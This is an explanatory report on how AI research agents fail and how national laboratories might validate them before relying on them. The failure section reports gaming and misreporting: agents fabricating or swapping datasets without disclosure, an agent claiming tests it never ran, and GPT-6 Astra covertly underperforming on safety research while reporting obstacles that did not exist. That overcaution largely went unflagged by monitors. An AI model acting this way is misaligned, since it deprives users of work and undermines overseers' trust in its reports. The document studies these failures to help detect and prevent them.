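Only four of the compounds A-Lab reported making have no earlier report in the table, so they are the obvious candidates for new discoveries. Leeman and colleagues had judged the original fits for three of them too poor to be evidence of anything. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should give almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate.

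Most of the remaining gap between 36 successes and three comes from how the two groups define success. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The two groups could therefore agree about what A-Lab made and still disagree about whether it succeeded. The article's definition is reasonable for judging whether a recipe gives roughly the right material, but too loose for judging whether the predicted crystal exists.

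The copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, still has the old claim in its one-line summary, which credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds. An agent that reads only the summary would pick up the wrong number.

### Where the errors entered

The robots worked well. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, faults interrupted about 3.9 per cent of operations. Most were mechanical, such as an arm failing to pick something up. The laboratory lost about 0.5 per cent of the samples to broken crucibles. These faults were hard to miss because they paused the task until a person dealt with them, but the errors that damaged the paper gave no warning.

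The first error was in the predictions, which didn't allow for disorder. The next was in choosing targets, where the team relied too much on a database label to decide what was unknown. For example, MgTi₂NiO₆ was accepted as a target although the ICSD already had a disordered crystal with the same proportions of elements, written as Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃. The leaked compound was an error in preparing the test of the recipes. The automated analysis then accepted poor or ambiguous fits. Accepting a wrong result is called a false accept.

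People also took part in the analysis and wrote "novel" in the paper's title. When the automated fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a success if it fitted. The original prediction had failed in these cases, but the team didn't treat that as a failure.

A-Lab's analysis of its measurements was not an independent check, because the predicted structure helped to train the neural network and was also the starting point for the fit. Measuring each sample's elemental composition would have helped with some of the doubtful cases, and Leeman and colleagues note that several chemical societies require this for new materials. Neutron diffraction can reveal some kinds of ordering that X-rays miss. A thorough literature search would have found many of the earlier reports without any new experiment.

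The chemist Latturner told Chemistry World that until AI systems learn to handle mixed sites, a knowledgeable human has to work out what was made. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one.

### New to a database or new to science

Similar disputes have followed other predictions. A generative model, which produces new crystal structures rather than choosing from a list, proposed TaCr₂O₆. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971. As with A-Lab, whether the predicted form counts as a new material depends on whether its ordering is real. To judge that from powder X-ray data, researchers have to compare how well an ordered and a disordered model fit.

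Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten others formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and many of the rest separated into other compounds.

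These researchers knew about the A-Lab dispute but were still misled by the labels. They learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that three of their targets were known compounds. One of these, YSnCu, is in the ICSD, but the Materials Project marks it as "theoretical", the label A-Lab's team had used to pick its targets.

Predictions can be much more accurate within a chemical family that chemists understand well. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 15 of 16 compounds predicted in one such family formed with the right ordered structure. By contrast, in a study of sulfides and selenides, researchers tried to make 15 candidates and made none.

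Researchers may also be able to identify likely disorder before making a material. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave more than 50 per cent for nine of the ten targets that formed disordered relatives, and 20 per cent or less for the three clear successes. Several other targets with low estimates didn't form at all, so the model is more useful for ruling out candidates than for predicting which will succeed.

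## How do research agents fail, and how often?

Some failures are obvious, such as when a program crashes, the agent runs out of time, or it reports that it couldn't finish. These waste computer time but don't mislead anyone. The more dangerous failures produce a finished result that looks fine.

One kind of failure is the silent error. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. Grid cells on a coast are part land and part sea, so the calculation should weight each cell by its share of land. The agent had a description of the data but didn't act on it, and left out the weighting. Its figure was within a few per cent of the correct values, close enough to pass a visual inspection.

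An agent can also bias a result without making a calculation error, for example by trying twenty methods and reporting only the best. It can misreport what it did, as URSA did when it reported alloy tests it had not run. It may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, or, without telling anyone, put in less effort than it could. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, so researchers have designed separate tests for them.

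### Traps for two AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning question and produce a research paper. They checked whether the systems chose easy tests, looked at the answers, picked measures that made their results look better or reported only their best results.

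Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle to rule out memorised answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because they controlled the rules and the labels, Luo and colleagues knew what an honest result would look like.

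In the test of easy choices, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed in random order under random names. The easier datasets had higher best known scores. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these scores, 47 per cent of its selections came from the easiest of five tiers. Without them the share was 18 per cent, about what chance would give. In 82 per cent of the runs where Agent Laboratory chose any datasets, it took the first four on the list. That doesn't inflate the results, because the order was random, but it's a poor way to choose a benchmark.

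Researchers are supposed to hold back test data for a final score. To catch systems that peek at it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of its labels. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 per cent, because it would disagree with every flipped label. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers.

Neither system peeked in any of its 20 runs, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up. The AI Scientist v2 did this in five runs and Agent Laboratory in two, and some of the resulting papers didn't mention it. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of those five runs. One of Agent Laboratory's two runs scored only 66 per cent, so the score alone would not have revealed the swap.

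The test of whether systems choose flattering measures gave them two equally reasonable ways to score a program, and noise in the test data lowered one of the scores. Neither system consistently favoured the measure with the higher score, but the order of the instructions affected which measures Agent Laboratory used. When the shape-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory used only that one in all 20 runs. When the colour-based measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with measures it had not been asked to use.

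The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing among their own experiments. Each has an internal scorer that picks the most promising candidate. Luo and colleagues gave each scorer five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. This change should not affect a sound scorer's choices. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each scorer picked the candidate with the best or worst training and validation results.

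| System | Best candidate, original scores | Best candidate, reversed test scores | Worst candidate, original scores | Worst candidate, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Choosing a method by its test score can make a worthless one look useful. Suppose an agent tries 20 programs that guess at random, and scores each on the same 100 two-choice test items. On average the programs get 50 per cent right, but the best of the 20 will typically get about 59. If the paper reports only that score, readers will think the program has learned something.

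These trials tested the scorers and did not measure how many finished papers hid worse runs. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a research-integrity conference that the agents had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper supports only the narrower claim that they sometimes made up or cut down datasets without disclosing it. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems already carry warnings about the need for human oversight.

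Both systems used models that are now well out of date, so the rates may not apply to current agents. But letting the scorer see test results is a design flaw that a more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix.

Luo and colleagues also asked an AI model to detect these problems. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time but still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. Auditors often won't have that material. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that 83 per cent of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

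### Four measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They borrowed four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Neither benchmark is about physics, but the measures would work for any task with a clear pass or fail.

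**Consistency** asks whether repeated runs give the same outcome. The team ran each task five times and calculated

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents can have the same average accuracy, say 70 per cent, but differ widely in consistency. One might solve the same 70 per cent of tasks every time and never solve the rest, which gives it a consistency of 1. The other might have a 70 per cent chance of solving each task, and with enough runs its consistency would settle at 0.16. The consistent agent is much easier to work with, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

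The full consistency score also covers how the agent worked. For each pair of runs, it compares the mix of actions and counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. For cost and running time, the score is e^(−v), where v is the typical variation divided by the average. If the cost typically varies by half its average, for example, that part of the score is 0.61.

**Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. The team made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, changed data formats and the names of tool settings, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

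**Predictability** asks whether the agent knows when it has failed. After each task, the agent states its confidence c, from 0 to 1. The score is

P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure reported with 90 per cent confidence therefore costs 0.81 on that task, and one reported with 10 per cent confidence costs 0.01.

Rabanser and colleagues also split predictability into two parts, calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration, they group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

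**Safety** here covers only rule-breaking, such as issuing an incorrect refund. An AI judge looks for breaches and rates the severity of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches. An agent that does something disastrous in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. The team therefore treats safety as a limit that an agent must not cross and leaves it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly describes agent failures as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic, and also proposes measuring whether a system can recover after a failure.

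Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely changed on the GAIA benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Surprisingly, most models coped well with broken tools, but many had trouble with reworded instructions.

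Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved on customer service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A laboratory that checks only the answers an agent is unsure about could therefore miss many of its mistakes. Recent models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

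The newest models in the study date from mid-2026 and predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one software set-up per benchmark. Where possible, they turned off randomness in the models' output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

### How errors add up

If an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one study. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of getting 20 steps right in a row, and a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 right.

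These figures are valid only if each outcome is independent of the others, which often isn't true. An agent that lacks the knowledge a task requires will fail it every time, and five runs that agree may all contain the same mistake. Within a study, one mistake can also cause others. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a linked set of problems about electrons in materials, and the error carried through the set.

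The arithmetic also treats every mistake as final, but agents do fix some of them. If an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 per cent. That repair rate is more realistic for some errors than for others. Coding agents routinely fix crashes, which give them a message to work from, but nothing prompts an agent to repair the missing land weighting in the river study. A long computational study may therefore fail because of one wrong assumption, even after the agent has fixed hundreds of bugs.

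### Scores on research projects

Reproducibility has been a weak point for agents. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite benchmarks on which accuracy in some settings was worse than random guessing. Newer models do much better on some similar tasks. *PHYRD* (2026) is a benchmark for reproducing and extending published theoretical physics. On a set of 29 tasks labelled "Discover", GPT-5.6 Sol earned 140 of the 153 points and full marks on 22 tasks. Qwen3.7-Max, the weakest of the models with a complete set of scores, earned 97.

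Scores are far lower when an agent has to do the whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks built from research that 42 physicists had carried out. The physicists reported that the original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent gets up to ten hours and a short brief, like the one a supervisor might give a new student. It must choose a method, find the literature, produce the numbers and write a paper. In one task, it has a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms, and must work out the laser setting at which a long chain of atoms switches from a disordered state to an ordered one.

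A FrontierPhysics run passes only if all its numbers fall within set tolerances and it meets every requirement the physicist considers essential. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 runs, or 27.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 per cent at its highest effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well on *PHYRD*, passed 7.1 per cent. Part of the drop comes from the marking, since *PHYRD* gives partial credit and FrontierPhysics does not.

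Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 77 runs, but 31 of them failed another essential requirement, so a check on the numbers alone would have accepted those 31.

Repeated runs of the same task also aren't independent. If Astra had a 23.2 per cent chance of passing on every attempt at every task, it would pass at least once in three attempts on about 55 per cent of tasks. It did so on only 30 per cent, or 17 tasks, and passed 39 of the 51 runs on those tasks. Astra can do some projects fairly dependably and others rarely or never. This is better for a laboratory than random failure, provided the laboratory can find out in advance which projects Astra can do.

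People then read the records of 168 Astra runs, which used a slightly lower effort setting, to find out what went wrong. Of the 143 runs that initially failed, 48 per cent involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough, 34 per cent poor physical intuition, 27 per cent problems with the literature and 26 per cent failure to follow instructions. (A run could have several faults.) Wrong physics or missing knowledge was a less common cause.

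One typical fault was circular self-verification, in which an agent's check of its own work relies on the same wrong assumption as the work. In the coffee example, the agent would confirm a cooling program with a second program that also leaves out evaporation, and the two would agree perfectly despite the error. Agents showed poor intuition when they couldn't tell which source of error in an experiment mattered most, or kept adjusting the wrong setting while debugging.

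The benchmark itself has errors. The readers found nine runs that had failed unfairly, and correcting these raised Astra's pass rate at that setting from 15 to 20 per cent. An AI model graded the written work, which could introduce further mistakes. But the standard is achievable, since the physicists' own papers or manuscripts, where available, scored 96 per cent on average against the same kind of criteria.

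Agents have trouble with data as well as with judgement. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite TerraBench, a set of 403 tasks using climate data, satellite images and similar material. Agents were much better at picking the right tool than at getting the right number, and more than 84 per cent of their numerical results fell outside the tolerance. Better tools may help a lot. In the river-basin evaluation, restricting the models to a catalogue of validated tools raised the share of tasks they solved on the first attempt from about 5 to 82 per cent, though there were only seven tasks. At Livermore, too, MADA's agents made fewer mistakes with narrow tools.

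### The same models on well-defined problems

Models can score low on whole projects and still be good at physics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for an average of under $3 each, and Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, each solved 46.

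Astra initially appeared to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. A laboratory that treats every disagreement with an expert as the agent's error will therefore sometimes be wrong. Opus's mistakes could also be subtle. In one problem, it used starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

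Each agent attempted the set once with web search and once without, so the study doesn't show how consistent they are. The problems also specify what to calculate, and most apply known methods to a new case. Chandra and colleagues note that in research a calculation like this comes late, after someone has chosen a worthwhile question and turned it into a solvable problem. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related problem when the original proves too hard. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that others' experience may differ.

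The gap between 98 per cent here and 23 per cent on FrontierPhysics suggests how to divide the work. In the reactor study, an engineer could reasonably expect a frontier agent to solve a clearly stated heat-flow equation, but would have much less reason to rely on it to decide which equation describes the accident.

Figures from everyday use fall between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the type of work, as the table shows. The table's figures for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских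 задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These are AI research tasks, but some have close equivalents at a national laboratory. Launching a training run is somewhat like preparing an input deck and submitting it to a supercomputer, and monitoring the run is like monitoring a simulation. If the pattern carries over, agents would be far more reliable at noticing when a job has gone wrong than at setting it up correctly.

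OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to delegate and may have chosen differently as the agents improved, so some of the rise since March could come from task selection instead of better agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### When an agent quietly tries less hard

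All these measurements depend on the agent doing its best. In August 2026, OpenAI staff began to doubt that GPT-6 Astra was doing so on AI safety research. It was adding unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed summary of OpenAI's November report.

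OpenAI tested whether the apparent purpose of a coding task affects how much of it a model completes. It used pairs of tasks with the same technical content, but the names in the code, the comments and the documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as work to make AI more capable. OpenAI scored the model's work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the checklist on the safety version and 16 per cent on the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

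Open refusals explain only a little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. Leaving out the runs in which Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back reduced it only to 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also left out every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that the doubts and the reduced effort are connected, but not that one caused the other.

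In everyday use, Astra's reasoning recorded a decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety-related requests and 0.11 per cent of capability research requests. The true rate could be higher, because most of the suspicious sessions contained no such obvious decision. OpenAI's monitoring systems also didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

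OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or hold back safety research as a strategy. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, and telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One automatic grader used at that stage somewhat favoured covert underperformance in certain tests, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause.

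Incomplete reporting is still a problem. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

OpenAI studied only AI research, so the same gap may not appear in physics. But a model could easily treat nuclear weapons work as ethically questionable, and a cursory search for a flaw in a component could look just like a thorough search that found nothing. A laboratory could adapt OpenAI's test by giving an agent the same heat-flow problem twice, labelled once as a reactor part and once as a warhead part, and comparing how much of the work it does each time.

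## What must an agent satisfy before a laboratory relies on it?

A laboratory that relies on an AI agent has to follow DOE's quality assurance order, which covers nearly everything the laboratories do but doesn't mention AI. The federal rules written for AI mostly exempt research. Expert bodies and the laboratories themselves recommend more specific requirements, such as trying an agent alongside staff before anyone acts on its results.

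### Federal rules on AI

The White House executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) mentions AI agents twice. It calls for agents that test hypotheses, explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows. The energy secretary must keep the mission's platform secure, identify its first datasets and models with provenance tracking, and set strict procedures for vetting its users. The order does not require anyone to verify or validate what an agent produces.

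The secretary had to review robotic laboratories at federal research sites by 22 July 2026, including "the related technical and operational standards needed". The review has to identify those standards but not set them, and it covers AI-directed experiments and manufacturing, not simulation. The secretary must also report each year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but doesn't have to count results that turned out to be wrong. If A-Lab's 41 compounds had come from a Genesis project, the secretary could have reported them as an advance without having to report the correction.

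*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and stop using it if they can't reduce the risks properly. High-impact uses include those affecting health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, according to the legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

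OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state, for each high-impact system in full use, whether they tested it before deployment and arranged an independent review, and whether they monitor it for harm, train its operators and have a fail-safe. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if it would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations.

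These safeguards would suit an agent that helps decide whether a reactor is safe, but M-25-21 excludes most of what the laboratories do. It doesn't apply to AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application for an agency. It also excludes AI that is part of a national security system. For those systems, OMB points to other policies, giving examples from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but none from the weapons laboratories.

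The legal definition of "agency" creates another gap because it excludes government-owned facilities that contractors run, including "laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". Contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, but the laboratories may not be completely exempt, since M-25-21 also covers AI used on behalf of an agency.

The research exemption would no longer cover an agent that DOE adopted to help decide whether a test reactor may restart. Agencies must also list a research system in their public or internal inventories once they have an approved agreement to move it into operations. Both rules depend on what happens to the agent, not its results, so a laboratory could pass an agent's temperature estimate to a reactor designer while the agent itself stayed in the research programme.

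There is a reasonable case for exempting research. A wrong idea in an exploratory study often wastes only some computer time, and some of OMB's safeguards, such as an appeals process for affected individuals, make little sense for research on a fusion capsule. The exemption is harder to defend when a study's results will be used in a design.

Another OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to include certain terms in their contracts for language models, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. GovExec (2025) reports that the terms require models to prioritise scientific inquiry and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is the closest OMB comes to regulating what an agent writes about its results. The protection is weak because a model can acknowledge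 uncertainty and still badly misstate how much there is.

### DOE's quality assurance order

DOE's *Quality Assurance* (2026), known as Order 414.1F, has no exemption for research and applies to both weapons and science laboratories. It took effect on 5 August 2026 and covers all work done by or for the department. Contracts extend it to the companies that run the laboratories. The main exceptions are activities that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates and the naval reactor programme, which follows its own equivalent. NNSA can also set its own policies.

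Each laboratory must have a quality assurance programme that meets ten criteria. These match the ten in the federal nuclear safety regulation, as DOE noted of the order's previous version. They cover matters such as staff training, records, purchasing and independent assessment, and several have clear consequences for agents:

- The contractor is responsible for meeting the requirements "regardless of the performer of the work", so it can't blame an agent.
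- Before a laboratory approves a design, people other than those who did the work must verify or validate it.
- The laboratory must test specified items, services and processes against established acceptance criteria.
- It must evaluate its suppliers and make sure they continue to provide acceptable products. A company that sells access to an AI model is presumably a supplier.

Laboratories apply these criteria through a "graded approach", in which the amount of analysis and paperwork depends on how hazardous and important the work is. They can't use it to skip a requirement.

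If an agent designed a reactor component, the order would require someone else to check the design. It's unclear whether a second AI agent would count, because the order refers to "individuals or groups" and its drafters probably had people in mind. A human reviewer could satisfy the wording while using the same simulation code and data as the agent, so the order doesn't guarantee an independent check.

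DOE has also narrowed its software requirements. The previous version, *Quality Assurance* (2024), covered all software and required laboratories to keep track of any that was important to their mission. The mandatory provisions now apply only to "safety software", which includes, at a minimum, software cited in an approved safety or hazard analysis. Laboratories decide whether to include any other software.

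This could leave out an agent that affects safety. Suppose a safety analysis cites the heat-flow code used in the reactor study but doesn't mention the agent that wrote the input decks. The agent may not count as safety software, as the code does, even though a wrong conductivity in a deck would make the code's answer wrong.

The 2026 order also made approval easier. A contractor's quality programme now counts as approved if DOE doesn't respond within 30 days, down from 90. DOE also dropped its stated preference for NQA-1, an established quality standard for nuclear facilities. Some laboratories may still have to follow the older software rules, because requirements already in a contract remain in force until someone changes the contract.

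### Guidance from agencies and laboratories

Other official guidance deals with agents only in part. NIST, the federal standards agency, signed an agreement with DOE in August 2026 to support the Genesis Mission. NIST plans to develop agents for manufacturing, starting with drones, and for detecting cyberattacks, but the announcement contains no standard for research agents. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) helps agencies decide when an AI system's inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records, which affects what they must keep. It does not cover how to check that the results are correct.

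Pacific Northwest National Laboratory uses the term "assured autonomy" for its effort to develop autonomous systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. Scott Godwin, who directs the laboratory's Center for Continuum Computing, described the effort at a conference in January 2026. The laboratory was setting up a team of experts in autonomous experiments. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), Godwin said that moving from science to impact in days instead of decades would require autonomy that is "assured" as well as capable. He gave no test for whether a system is assured.

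### Sandia's trust ratings

Researchers at Sandia, with colleagues from Los Alamos and Virginia Tech, have proposed a more concrete way to describe how much users know about a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates a system on five dimensions, each from level 1 (not addressed) through 2 (basic) and 3 (systematic) to 4 (comprehensive). A system must meet every requirement for a level to reach it. Each rating applies to a particular task, so a system used for several tasks may need several ratings.

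The model was tried on two systems. One was ChatGPT running GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with nonproliferation agreements. The other was a set of PhaseNet models, neural networks that pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data, trained on recordings from Italy for use by an analyst looking for earthquakes there.

| Dimension | What it measures | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
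|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well people know the system's performance on the task | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Whether people have measured its systematic errors and its response to changed conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | How far users can understand how it reached a result | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse, tampering and leaks | 2 | 1 |
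| Usability | How well the interface, training and documentation suit users | 3 | 1 |

A high level on the first dimension means that people know the system's performance well, even if that performance is poor. PhaseNet got level 3 because its developers had measured it on the right kind of data and could say that it found 80 per cent of wave arrivals, give or take 5 points. ChatGPT had done well on general science questions, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear ones. Steinmetz and colleagues found only one public set of nuclear questions, and it had just 100. If a model got 90 of them right, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 84 and 96 per cent.

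GPT-4 is long out of date, so its ratings matter less than the reasons for them. ChatGPT got level 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. An agent built on any commercial model with private weights would have the same problem, however thoroughly a laboratory tested it. Steinmetz and colleagues allow users to treat some criteria as irrelevant to their task, and a laboratory might reasonably treat transparency that way if it had strong evidence about the agent's performance.

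The model also sets no pass mark. It could place an agent at level 2 for robustness, but users have to decide whether that is enough for a reactor. Steinmetz and colleagues intend the model mainly to organise discussion of such questions, and they acknowledge that some criteria are subjective.

### The National Academies' staged trials

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) goes further and describes how a system should earn its place. It deals with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Language models are one kind. For high-consequence uses it recommends a series of trials. A model that steers the plasma in a fusion device would go through them like this:

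1. **Acceptance criteria.** Before testing, the team sets numerical limits for accuracy, stability and response time, for a stated task and range of conditions.
2. **Simulator trials.** The model controls a detailed simulation of the plasma. The team measures how often it breaks a constraint and how badly it does in the worst case.
3. **Hardware trials.** The model runs on the control hardware that it will use in service.
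4. **Shadow mode.** The model receives live data from the real device. The team logs its outputs, but nothing acts on them.
5. **Deployment.** The model takes control only if it met the criteria in the simulator and hardware trials. A simpler, certified controller stands by in case it fails.
6. **Requalification.** If anyone changes the data, the model, the controller or the range of conditions, the team has to qualify the model again.

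Setting the criteria first stops people from adjusting the definition of success to fit the results. A-Lab's team made a similar adjustment when it counted disordered versions of its targets as successes.

The scheme's condition for deployment refers to the simulator and hardware trials but sets no criteria for shadow mode, the live stage in which a model first encounters conditions that nobody thought to simulate. A laboratory using the scheme should add criteria for it.

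When a model fails validation, the National Academies recommend limiting it to the conditions where the evidence is good enough. Elsewhere it would move to an advisory or exploratory role, in which people don't rely on its suggestions, or return to shadow mode until it requalifies. In the reactor study, an agent might do well at high pump speeds and badly at low ones, where the water begins to boil. The engineers could keep using it for the high speeds and treat its low-speed results as suggestions.

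The evidence required also depends on the use. For exploratory science, it may be enough that results are reproducible and obey basic physics. Regulatory work also needs a complete record of data and training decisions, and uncertainty estimates that have proved accurate on relevant data. Real-time control needs guaranteed response times and a safe way to fail.

Requalifying agents will be a burden for laboratories that use commercial models, because companies release new versions every few months. If qualifying an agent takes three months, a laboratory could spend most of its time either testing or running an old model. Skipping requalification is worse, since a company could change the model halfway through a study and nobody would know whether the earlier tests still applied. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest treating models like instruments, with recorded versions, regular evaluation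 and planned retirement.

The National Academies concluded that the methods for checking traditional simulation codes don't carry over directly to foundation models, and that equivalent methods don't yet exist. They therefore consider these models suitable for exploratory science, surrogate modelling and advice, but not for operational roles until DOE has developed standards for them. They also expect AI to increase the need for physical experiments to validate its predictions.

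### The 2026 roadmap

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues added four milestones on trust and governance to their two-year roadmap in July 2026. Three are due in the first year: verification and validation across the whole life of an experiment, a benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency, and screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment. The fourth, a common system of agent identity and governance across institutions, is due in the second year.

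One proposal for verification is to treat physical laws as hard limits that an agent can't trade away for a better score. Software would also check citations and reported results automatically when someone submits a paper. The benchmark should measure the time spent on verification as well as the number of discoveries, so that readers can see whether an agent still saves time after someone has checked its work.

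These milestones name agents explicitly, but the community can choose whether to adopt them. The timetable looks ambitious, since Ferreira da Silva and colleagues rated none of the fourteen milestones in the previous year's roadmap as fully achieved. They rated six as partly achieved, seven as still open and one as needing to be reframed.

### Acceptance criteria for a reactor study

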